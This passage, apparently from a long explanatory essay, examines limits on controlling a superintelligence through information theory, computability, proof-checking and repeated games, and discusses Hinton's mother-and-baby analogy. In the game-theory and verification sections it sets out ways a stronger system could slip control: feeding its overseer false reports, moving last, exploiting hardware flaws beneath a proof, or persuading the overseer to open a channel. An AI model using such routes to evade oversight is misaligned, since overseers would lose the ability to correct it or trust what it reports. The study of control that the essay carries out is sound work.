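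Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and pressing a button switches it. Pressing the button blindly leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off, so ΔH<sub>open</sub> is zero. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information and can always leave the lamp off. If it misjudges the lamp 11 per cent of the time, it gains only about half a bit, and about half a bit of uncertainty remains even if the controller makes the best use of what it saw.

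Unplugging a lamp, by contrast, leaves it off whether or not anyone checked it first. Shutting down a system may therefore require almost no information, and an overseer who understands nothing about the system can do it as long as they can still cut the power. The overseer does need information to decide when to shut the system down and to get any use from it before then.

This bound covers a single act of control. Around 2000, several groups of control theorists proved the data-rate theorem, which covers ongoing control. If a vehicle's distance from its intended path would quadruple at each step without correction, the controller needs more than log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of feedback per step.

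Suppose the controller knows where the vehicle is to within a stretch one metre wide. A message of R bits can distinguish 2<sup>R</sup> cases, so it can narrow the stretch to 1/2<sup>R</sup> of its width. The vehicle's own motion then makes the stretch four times as wide, and gusts of wind can add as much as another metre. With one bit per step, the uncertainty can reach 2,047 metres after ten steps. With two bits it can reach 11 metres and keep growing. With three it never exceeds 2 metres. A more intelligent controller could not make up for the missing bits, because it would still have to act differently in cases that look the same to it. If a system has several independent errors that grow, the number of bits needed is the sum of what each error requires.

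The theorem also shows when control is possible, which people who cite it as a limit tend to leave out. With three bits per step, the controller can keep the vehicle within a fixed distance of its path forever, even if an enemy chooses the gusts, as long as each gust stays within its limit. This proves that indefinite control is possible, though the only thing controlled is the vehicle's distance from its path. The proof assumes that the error always grows at the same rate and that the messages arrive intact.

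The second assumption matters a great deal over unlimited time. Alexey Matveev and Andrey Savkin showed in 2007 that if disturbances never stop and every message sent over a noisy channel has some chance of being mistaken for any other, a long enough run of misread messages will eventually push the error past any limit. Shannon's methods can make such a run extremely rare, but not impossible.

### The slow chief executive

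Aguirre compares people overseeing a superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50 the speed of his company, so that a year at the company is about a week for him. Aguirre thinks the executive's slowness, his limited capacity for information and the difference between his goals and the company's together make his control tenuous at best.

Some of these three handicaps are more serious than others, and the data-rate theorem helps show which. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second, far below the rate at which the senses take in data. At that rate, the chief executive can process 288,000 bits in an eight-hour working day. Fifty days pass at the company in that time, so he has 5,760 bits for each company day. Controlling an error that doubles every company day takes just over one bit a day, so by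 this count he could keep thousands of separate errors in check.

Delay is a much bigger problem for him. While he sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass at the company, and an error that doubles daily grows about 100,000-fold. If the damage is permanent, no number of bits in the morning will undo it. He can still manage whatever changes slowly, such as a debt that doubles every few years. Sandberg (2018), which discusses the effects of faster computing, also lists the inability to track fast change as a way to lose control. It adds that fast decisions may not be better, because they may rest on little data.

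The difference in goals affects even the bits that the chief executive receives, because his staff write the reports. But even parties who are trying to agree can need a lot of communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, models a group of agents, some of them human, who have to reach approximate agreement on each of a list of objectives with high probability. Nayebi proved a lower bound on the communication they need. The bound grows with the number of objectives and agents, and greater computing power or rationality does not remove it.

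Specifying a number to within one part in a thousand takes about ten bits, so a million unrelated numbers take about ten million bits. A good internet connection carries that in a fraction of a second, but a person working at 10 bits per second would need more than eleven days of nonstop work.

Nayebi concludes that nobody can convey all human values to an AI, so people should settle on fewer objectives. He also recommends that overseers concentrate on situations where failure would be most serious, since they cannot sample everything. His result is a limit on agreement about a long list of objectives, and an overseer who only wants the AI to respect a few constraints has much less to communicate.

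### From a limit to an impossibility

A weaker overseer may be able to control a stronger system even with fewer responses and fewer bits, because Ashby's law does not require it to match the system bit for bit. The variety that counts is in the outcomes the overseer wants to tell apart. If the ferry pilot only wants to miss the rocks, she needs only one safe setting for each current, and the same two settings may cover all eight. *Requisite Variety*, a forum post about overseeing AI, describes a future like this, in which the system grows more complex but the number of disturbances that people must handle per unit of time stays constant. It also describes one in which people think too slowly and lose control even though the AI wants them to have it.

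Machines can also widen the overseer's channel. The X-29, an experimental American aircraft that first flew in 1984, was too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided. Its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second, while the pilot decided where to go. He supplied only a small part of the information that kept the aircraft in the air, but he was still in control of the flight. Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for being in control. They consider how often a controller can intervene as well as how much force it has, and a pilot with a computer does far better on both than a pilot alone. The X-29's computers had no aims of their own, but a clever assistant might, so an overseer who relies on one has to control it too.

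A system that resists is harder to control than a river or an unstable aircraft. In Ashby's game the disturbance moves first and the regulator replies. Suppose instead that the pilot must set the rudder first, and an opponent who has seen her choice then picks the current. If each rudder setting leads to the rocks in just one current, a different one for each setting, the opponent can wreck the boat every time, even though the pilot could always avoid the rocks if she moved last. A system much faster than its overseer will usually have the last move.

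The data-rate theorem assumes that errors grow at a fixed rate, but a resisting system might find a way to make them grow faster. The theorem also assumes that whoever encodes the messages cooperates with the controller. If the stronger system writes the reports, the overseer may learn nothing useful from them, even at a thousand bits per step.

The minimums in these theorems are therefore too low for an overseer who faces resistance. But the overseer may still be able to meet a higher minimum, and none of the theorems rules that out. Much depends on who moves last and who controls the channel, and designers can influence both before the system runs. For example, a bank that holds every large transfer until a second person approves it gives a human the last move over a much faster computer.

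### A limit on the stronger side

All the limits so far apply to the overseer. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, looks for a limit on the advantage of the stronger party. In this model an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time, and most of them lead nowhere. The agent's intelligence, β, is its chance of picking the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that are productive. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

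β + (1 − β)r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of success and an agent with a β of 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the stronger agent finds its next success about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises towards 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds 9, however difficult the subject.

Luuk checked this with simulations in which agents could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. The stronger agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the weaker one in a digital setting, where a test took one unit of time, and 8.9 times as fast in a physical setting, where a test took 100 units. Luuk then added ten chokepoints, which were steps that needed outside authorisation. Each took 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. With the chokepoints, the stronger agent finished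 2.8 times as fast in the digital setting and 5.5 times as fast in the physical one.

The chokepoints slowed the stronger agent proportionally more. In the digital setting, its time rose from 10.5 units to 51.5, while the weaker agent's rose from about 90 to 146. The stronger agent had wasted very little time on useless tests, so waiting for approval made up most of its new total.

The figure of nine is only the ratio of two numbers that Luuk chose, and the 0.1 is a setting of the model rather than a measurement of human researchers. When Luuk gave the weaker agent a β of 0.009, the ceiling was 100 and the simulated advantage reached 55. Because β is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the model rules out an unlimited advantage over any agent whose β is above zero. But it does so by treating intelligence only as skill in choosing what to test next.

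The model also assumes that a test takes the same time whoever runs it, which Luuk calls its strongest structural commitment. A cleverer agent might invent an instrument that makes all later tests faster, and Luuk concedes that the simulation leaves this out. It also omits competition between agents and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. The cap therefore limits how fast a system can discover things by experiment, but not how fast it can act on what it already knows. Digital experiments may take almost no time, and Luuk accepts that escalation could then be fast even with a modest advantage.

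A ninefold advantage is also substantial by the standard of the data-rate theorem, since an overseer facing changes nine times as fast would need nine times as many bits per hour and would have to react in a ninth of the time. The chokepoints are the more useful part of the model because they slow the whole process to a pace people can follow, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor.

In the simulation, however, no agent can get around a chokepoint. Luuk admits that this kind of control would be futile if every complex system had a flaw that led to critical authority and a superintelligence was sure to find it. He replies that superintelligence alone does not guarantee success, because the agent would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do this depends on how engineers built the particular bank or power station,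 and neither Luuk's formula nor the theorems about bits can settle that.

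## Computability: why no program can certify every program

The limits on bits and reaction time apply to an overseer who knows too little or acts too late. An overseer with the stronger system's complete code, and unlimited time to study it before it runs, still faces a limit from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. The best-known claimed proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence is based on this limit.

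### Halting

In 1936 Turing asked whether one program could tell, for every program and input, whether the program would stop or run forever. Running a program long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Suppose someone had written such a program, H, which always gives the right answer in finite time. Anyone could then use H to write another program, G, which works like this:

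1. G takes the code of any program as its input.
2. It runs H to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own code.
3. If H's answer is "stops", G runs forever. If H's answer is "runs forever", G stops.

Suppose G is given its own code. If H's answer is "stops," G runs forever, and if it is "runs forever," G stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program always answers it correctly in finite time.

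A more sophisticated H would also fail, because G can be built from any proposed H by adding a few lines. The halting problem therefore does not arise from a capability gap. Even a superintelligence could not write H, so it could not predict what every program written by a human beginner would do.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything else people want to know about a program's behaviour. One example is whether a program ever sends an email. Some program A does, and a program that silently runs forever does not. For any program P, we can build a new program that first runs P with its output suppressed and then, if P stops, does whatever A does. The new program sends an email exactly when P stops, so anyone who could always tell whether a program sends an email could solve the halting problem. For a property that the silent program does have, the same argument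 works for the opposite property.

Rice's theorem covers what a program does, not how its code is written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. This exception is useful to an overseer. Suppose that only one instruction in a programming language can send an email, and that programs cannot rewrite themselves. A program without that instruction never sends an email, and the overseer can confirm that the instruction is absent by reading the code once. If the overseer rejects every program that contains the instruction, its only mistakes will be rejecting programs that never reach it.

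### The containment proof

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to AI. They imagine a program, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running program R on input D would harm humans. A second program, Control(R, D), blocks R if it would cause harm and lets it run otherwise. Containment, as they define it, requires the overseer to allow every harmless program as well as stop every harmful one.

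The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input I for T. HaltHarm first runs T on I in isolation, so that this step cannot hurt anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out an instruction called HarmHumans. It therefore harms humans exactly when T stops. If Harm existed, it could determine whether HaltHarm harms humans, and therefore whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm does not exist.

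The proof is correct, but nothing in it so far concerns superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, that the state of the world can contain any such program, and that the superintelligence's language includes an instruction that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem.

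Some readers draw much broader conclusions from this result. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider cites it as one of five reasons why complete containment is "fundamentally impossible", and recommends risk management instead. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways.

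The obvious reply is that an overseer has to judge one particular system, not every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

This reply is right about most programs, but HaltHarm is an exception. It is one particular program, yet no algorithm can decide which inputs make it harmful, because it runs whatever program it is given. If a superintelligence did the same, its overseers would have no general way to tell which inputs make it harmful, even if they knew exactly which system they had. CSER therefore also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. Engineers could build one that does not, and problems worth solving do not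 require it to. As Turing pointed out, a person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, but nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this. They say that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They say a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change cannot be so restricted. But a program can take in enormous amounts of data and still perform a fixed number of steps on it. The harder case is an AI agent that writes and runs new programs, because it can write any program, including HaltHarm. Its overseer needs a rule for deciding which of those programs may run.

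### Refusing to run what nobody can certify

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must decide from the code which ones to allow. The gatekeeper has a rulebook and can approve a program only with a certificate, a piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A program must never perform a forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls "opening the safe".

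Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe, and the number of steps it took certifies the violation. But no rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can certify every safe one. For any such rulebook, someone can write a program that searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. The certificate therefore doesn't exist, and the program is safe, but the rulebook cannot certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

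Another of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but nobody has proved that none exists.

A gatekeeper can refuse to run either program at little loss, because few people need them. If it may answer "I don't know" and refuses every program it is unsure about, it can avoid ever approving a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues say that a gatekeeper can at best achieve a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but all of those errors can be refusals of harmless programs. Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that the gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or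 omit any other program.

A gatekeeper who accepts only certified programs loses the useful programs that nobody can certify, and computability theory does not establish how many there are. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, a short test was usually right, and the errors came from programs written to defeat the checker. A hostile AI might well write such programs, but a gatekeeper who demands a certificate would refuse them.

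Some limits are harder to enforce than "never open the safe". Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. With one secret it publishes the report immediately, and with the other it first tries to solve a puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the second report never appears and its absence reveals the secret, but an observer can never be sure that the report isn't just late. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can certify all the programs that comply with this rule, and that none can certify all the violations either. The same is true of the rule that a program must eventually answer every request.

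### Finite machines and finite horizons

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory and time, which real computers lack. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2<sup>m</sup> states, so without outside input it must return to an earlier state within 2<sup>m</sup> steps and then repeat itself forever. If it does no harm in those steps, it never will, so its safety is decidable. But this check can be impractical, because even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

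*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing AI systems for certification from the start, by building them from operations already proved to be aligned and requiring every system to halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes only one fixed system decidable at a time, and that no algorithm can certify a safety rule across all finite systems, which would be necessary if the AI rewrites itself. He accepts that people could in principle verify one fixed finite system, though it might take an impractical amount of computation, so for a system that does not change, the dispute is about how much computation verification would take.

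Pérez-Acle calculated a minimum time for checking some programs. Suppose that every program must finish within T steps, and that a checker is supposed to predict correctly, for every program, whether it will open the safe in that time. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, the prediction is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take about as long, on some programs, as running them in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can do no damage.

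A similar argument applies to memory. A checker that always gives the right answer about programs using m bits of memory must use more than about m bits. This theorem resembles Yampolskiy's claim that a controller has to be at least as smart as what it controls. But it applies only to a checker that works alone and must classify every program. A checker that can leave some programs unclassified can be much smaller.

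*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design for a corrigible agent and proves one result for unlimited time and one for limited time. Nayebi asks what overseers could do if an attacker had rewritten the agent, since they might then be facing any agent at all. No program can decide, for every agent, whether it has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof uses the same trick as HaltHarm, an agent that misbehaves only if some program stops. It still works if the agent and the checker can both consult the same outside source, such as the records of an oversight procedure.

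The second result concerns safety over a fixed number of steps, which the overseer chooses. Nayebi claims that a randomised test can certify this in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The test runs the agent many times in a simulated environment, adds noise to each result to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the average violation rate is below one quarter.

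Nayebi defines safety as a zero chance of violation within the chosen period, and the test does not establish that. Given enough runs, an agent that misbehaves one time in ten will almost always pass. A stricter cut-off would help, but sampling cannot distinguish a zero chance from a tiny one. For example, an agent might pick a 100-digit number at random and misbehave only if that number is the combination to a certain lock. Sampling can still put an upper limit on the risk. If 3,000 independent runs pass without a violation, and nobody has added noise to the results, an overseer can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of a violation is below 1 in 1,000 per run.

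That guarantee is useful for a short task if the simulation matches the real environment. It does not cover anything after the period ends, so an overseer who wants lasting control has to stop the agent and certify it again, and each new period adds risk.

### Letting the stronger system find the proof

The stronger system can search for the certificate, leaving the overseer only to check it. The search can be endless, but checking is routine enough for a simple machine. The stronger system might write a program for some task, find a proof that the program stays within the overseer's limits, and hand over both. The overseer's checker then makes sure that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea for ordinary software in 1996, under the name "proof-carrying code".

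Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, as work on Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres has shown. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and a team of colleagues then rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014. One of the programs they used relies on a core of a few hundred lines of code, short enough for a person to examine.

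The overseer only has to trust the checker and understand the statement that the proof establishes, not read the proof itself. This greatly weakens Yampolskiy's objection that nobody could read a proof a billion pages long. The stronger system's motives don't affect the check, because the checker rejects a false step whether it is a lie or a mistake.

This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the stronger system only has to prove the safety of one program that does the job, not of every safe program. Gödel's theorem implies that, in any given system of axioms, some safe programs cannot be proven safe, and the overseer would refuse to run those. The capability gap helps, because a system that is better at searching can find useful programs with proofs where a weaker one would find none. The overseer controls which programs run for as long as those programs stay unchanged and the stronger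 system has no other way to act.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro based a proposal on this asymmetry in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They wanted powerful AI to run only on hardware that will not run software without a proof that it meets human requirements, and argued that this was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Part of their plan was to use AI to extract what neural networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to prove things about.

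David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification in the model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

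Both proposals were still largely research programmes in 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warned in 2025 that sound models of the world "remain challenging to construct". It also noted that a system may be able to turn only some of its knowledge into verified code. Similarly, a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that captures how she recognises her mother.

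*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents built on language models. It lists five goals for these methods: approve only safe plans, approve all safe plans, work at scale, connect formal terms to the real situation, and leave the agent useful. No current method achieves all five. The most mature method, and the only one in demonstrated commercial use, is to monitor an agent as it runs, which gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. Programs that translate ordinary-language instructions into formal specifications usually produce valid formulas, but the formulas often mean the wrong thing, so a proof based on one may reassure people about a rule that nobody intended.

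There has been more progress in reducing the labour that verification requires. Verified software used to take experts years to produce, and few programmers could do it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, expects AI coding agents to make verification practical for much more of the infrastructure that AI runs on. It adds that verification cannot remove every risk.

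The main objection to all of this is that a proof about a model of the world applies to the world only if the model is accurate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. In 2014 other researchers showed that a program could flip bits in many ordinary memory chips just by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. The next year engineers at Google used this effect to take over laptops, with a program that needed only to read memory it was allowed to read. A proof that assumed memory keeps its contents would still have been valid as mathematics, but its conclusion about those laptops would have been false.

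This objection is less serious for some limits than for others. Proving that a program sends messages only through one checked channel requires a model of a computer, which engineers designed and understand fairly well, while proving that it harms nobody requires a model of everything it could affect, including human bodies and minds. *Containment Verification* (2026) covers only the easier kind of limit, on which actions an AI may take through a defined interface. Even there, no formal proof connects its model to the timing or hardware of the running system. It also does not cover truthfulness or non-deception, so a system could satisfy every proved rule and still persuade its overseer to open the channel.

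The ability that makes a superintelligence good at finding proofs would also make it good at finding where their assumptions fail.

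## Repeated games: a simple player who fixes a cleverer opponent's score

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player who remembers only the last round of a repeated game can fix the long-run average score of an opponent who remembers every round. The player doesn't need to inspect the opponent or understand his plans.

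The game is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they score 3 points each, and if both defect, they score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would score more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can base the next move on earlier rounds.

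### Holding the opponent at 2

Suppose that the simple player looks only at the last round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

| Her last move | His last move | His score | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 2/3 |
| cooperate | defect | 5 | 0 |
| defect | cooperate | 0 | 2/3 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1/3 |

His long-run average is then 2, whatever he does. If he always defects, she never cooperates twice in a row, and she cooperates a third of the time after a round in which both defected, so she cooperates in a quarter of all rounds. He scores 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest, which averages 2. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in two thirds of the rounds. He scores 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, which also averages 2.

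The four probabilities come from one formula. Take 1 if she cooperated last time and 0 if she defected, then subtract one third of the amount by which his score exceeded 2. If c<sub>t</sub> is the chance that she cooperates in round t, and s<sub>t</sub> is his expected score in that round, then

c<sub>t+1</sub> = c<sub>t</sub> − (s<sub>t</sub> − 2)/3

Adding this up over N rounds shows that his expected total differs from 2N by exactly 3(c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>N+1</sub>). Both chances lie between 0 and 1, so the difference cannot exceed 3 points, however long they play. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proves a limit of this kind for a family of strategies and uses these payoffs as an example. After 1,000 rounds, his expected average is within 0.003 of the target. Luck can push his actual total further from 2N, but his average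 still settles at 2.

This calculation doesn't depend on how he chooses his moves, so a better memory cannot help him. Press and Dyson also proved a more general result: against a player who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory gets the same average scores as some strategy that also remembers one round. That equivalent strategy cooperates after each of the four outcomes at the same rate as the long-memory player does. He may see patterns in the last thousand rounds, but she cannot react to them, so to her his moves might as well be random choices made at those rates. Changing his strategy on every move doesn't help him either.

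Press found these strategies by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he says that a program he had written to search for stable strategies kept crashing. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects his own score, which is false against certain opponents. Press and Dyson named the family "zero-determinant" strategies, after a step in their proof. Mathematicians already knew how to fix an opponent's score. Ueda credits the discovery to a 1997 article by Maarten Boerlijst, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund.

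With these payoffs, she can fix his average score at any value from 1 to 3. She cannot fix it outside that range, because he averages at least 1 if he always defects and at most 3 if he always cooperates.

She cannot fix her own score in the same way. While she holds him at 2, she averages about 3.67 if he always cooperates but only 0.75 if he always defects, which is less than the 1 point she could guarantee herself by always defecting. He can therefore lower her score as far as he likes within that range without lowering his own. An overseer in her position would control how much the stronger system gains, but could not control how much it harms the overseer.

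### From his score to his moves

Under the theorem, he can still choose either move in every round. If he only wants points, he has no reason to prefer one move to the other, because his average will be 2 whatever he does. To influence his moves, she has to make his score depend on them.

Press and Dyson suggest that she could do this by changing the target. For example, she might raise or lower his score according to some property of his last 1,000 moves, rewarding whatever behaviour she wanted. She would then need a longer memory and would have to change the target slowly, because his behaviour becomes clear only after many rounds.

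She can also use a fixed strategy that ties the two scores together. Under one such strategy, her average gain above 1 point a round is three times his, so she earns more whenever he does. He does best by always cooperating, which gives him an average of 1.91 points a round and her 3.73. If he only adjusts his play to earn more points, she can leave the strategy running unchanged.

A cleverer opponent might realise that she could change her strategy. He could then defect every time, which leaves both of them with 1 point a round, and hope that she gives in and offers a fairer split. This only works if she is watching and willing to respond, so his intelligence gives him no influence over a player who has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

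These strategies also work on people. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, computers using them enforced the intended relation between their own scores and those of their human opponents. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one. The subjects were far more intelligent than the few lines of code they played against, but they could choose between only two moves.

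### Where such strategies fail

Press and Dyson say that their result on memory holds when the players repeat a game with the "same allowed moves and same payoff matrices". The two players therefore have the same range of actions, and the opponent is stronger only in memory and planning. The opponent cannot leave the game or change its rules, which people fear a superintelligence would do.

Small changes to the game can let the cleverer player escape this control. If he finds a way to earn 2.5 points instead of 1 when both players defect, he can average about 3.1 against the strategy in the table by always defecting. No other strategy can hold him at 2 either, because he earns at least 2.5 whenever he defects. He can also leave if he finds another game that pays more than 2 a round.

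He could also lie about his moves. If he always defects but convinces her that he always cooperates, she will cooperate two thirds of the time, and he will average about 3.7. If she instead mistakes a random tenth of his defections for cooperation, he will average only about 2.1 by always defecting. An overseer with a slightly unreliable view of the stronger system may therefore keep nearly all of this control, but one who relies on the system's own reports may have none.

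Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found that a player can fix the opponent's expected score only if the game also has a high enough chance of continuing after each round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that chance has to be at least one half.

A player can sometimes still use zero-determinant strategies when payoffs change, as long as she knows how they can change. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) gives conditions under which this is possible in a changing environment, whatever rule governs the changes. The result does not help against an opponent who invents a payoff the player never considered.

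Control also weakens as the number of players grows, and *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that one player has very limited control over the others in a large group. Extortion has a further problem in a population where successful strategies spread, because extortioners meet each other. If each of two players insists on twice the other's gain, neither gains anything, as Sigmund and Nowak point out in the Edge discussion.

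*Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) describes a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran among about 20 strategies. A strategy that demanded twice the opponent's gain came second in matches won but second to last in total points. *The Art of War* reports that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze later found zero-determinant strategies to be generally unstable in evolving populations, though they can do well if players recognise their opponents.

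This is all consistent with the theorem, which covers play against one opponent and doesn't address whether control is profitable. But overseers may also be competing in a population. A company that accepted lower profits to keep its AI under control could lose business to one that did not.

### Mother and baby

Many people would find an example from nature more reassuring than a theorem about an artificial game. The best-known example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. When Lazarus (2023) asked him about the danger of AI in *The godfather of AI*, an interview in The Spectator (6 May 2023), Hinton looked for cases where a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He said a mother and baby were "the only example I know of".

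At that time he thought the example offered little comfort. He said the mother "is wired so that she can't stand the baby crying" and cares about its welfare. He added that the gap in intelligence between mother and baby is smaller than the gap people will face with AI. By 12 August 2025 he had turned the example into a proposal. At a conference in Las Vegas he called it "the right model" and said companies should give AI maternal instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A year later he told CNN that he did not believe people could keep control of smarter systems by "just outthinking them" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

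A baby can influence its mother, for example by crying until she gets out of bed at night. But she acts on her own judgement of what is good for the baby, which Yampolskiy calls delegated control, so she has it vaccinated even if it screams at the sight of the needle. The baby can't set limits on her behaviour, or make her care again if she stopped. Hinton himself seems to accept this when he says that "you can't fire your mother", as quoted by TechCentral.ie.

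The mother's motive came from evolution. Babies whose parents ignored them were less likely to survive and have children, so the tendency to respond to crying spread. Zhao (2025), who interviewed Hinton at a conference, reports that he also explains the mother's behaviour by evolution. The baby benefits from an arrangement that existed before it was born and that it could never have set up itself. People who build a superintelligence would have to give it a motive to defer or to care before they could depend on it as a baby depends on its mother.

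Evolution is not a very encouraging model for that job. After millions of years and a vast number of attempts, it still produces some human mothers who neglect, abandon or even kill their babies. The species survives because most do not, but humanity could not tolerate a similar failure rate in a superintelligence. A commenter in the forum discussion *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* thinks a healthy maternal relationship may not be a terrible target, but says engineers are very far from being able to hit it precisely.

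The example doesn't last indefinitely either. The gap in ability between a baby and its mother closes within about twenty years, while the gap between people and AI may keep widening. Hinton answers that the stronger party would choose to keep its instinct. At the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he said that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he wants AI designed so that, likewise, it would not remove its concern for people even if it could rewrite its own code. If that worked, the AI's concern would keep people safe, but they still would not control it.

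A fetus is a better example than a baby, because it has a physical hold on its mother that does not depend on her feelings. Sapiens describes how the human placenta attaches to the wall of the uterus and regulates the flow of nutrients in the fetus's favour. Placental hormones make the mother less sensitive to insulin, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the fetus, but her body partly resists by producing more insulin. The fetus's control is therefore partial, and it ends after nine months.

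Hinton considered Covid as an example of a weaker party controlling a stronger one, but rejected it because the virus, he told Lazarus, is "not in charge". Some parasites do control their hosts. A fungus of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant leave its nest, climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto a leaf, where the ant dies and the fungus releases its spores. The fungus has no brain, so a large gap in intelligence does not by itself protect the stronger party from control. But the fungus evolved alongside ants for millions of years, and the ants could not study it or redesign themselves. People would have no such history with a new superintelligence, which might be able to study them and redesign itself.

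Two readers of The Guardian objected when Hinton repeated his claim in December 2024. One of them, George Burt, cited slavery and political oppression (Withers and Burt, 2025, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). Slave owners were not more intelligent than the people they enslaved, and many were surely less so. They kept control through weapons, laws and organisation, which gave them a much wider range of actions. Their example shows that intelligence does not decide who rules when both sides are human, but it is weak evidence about an intelligence gap far larger than any between two people. Their control also did not last. In Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony, enslaved people revolted in 1791, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804.

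## The off-switch game: a stronger agent with a reason to defer

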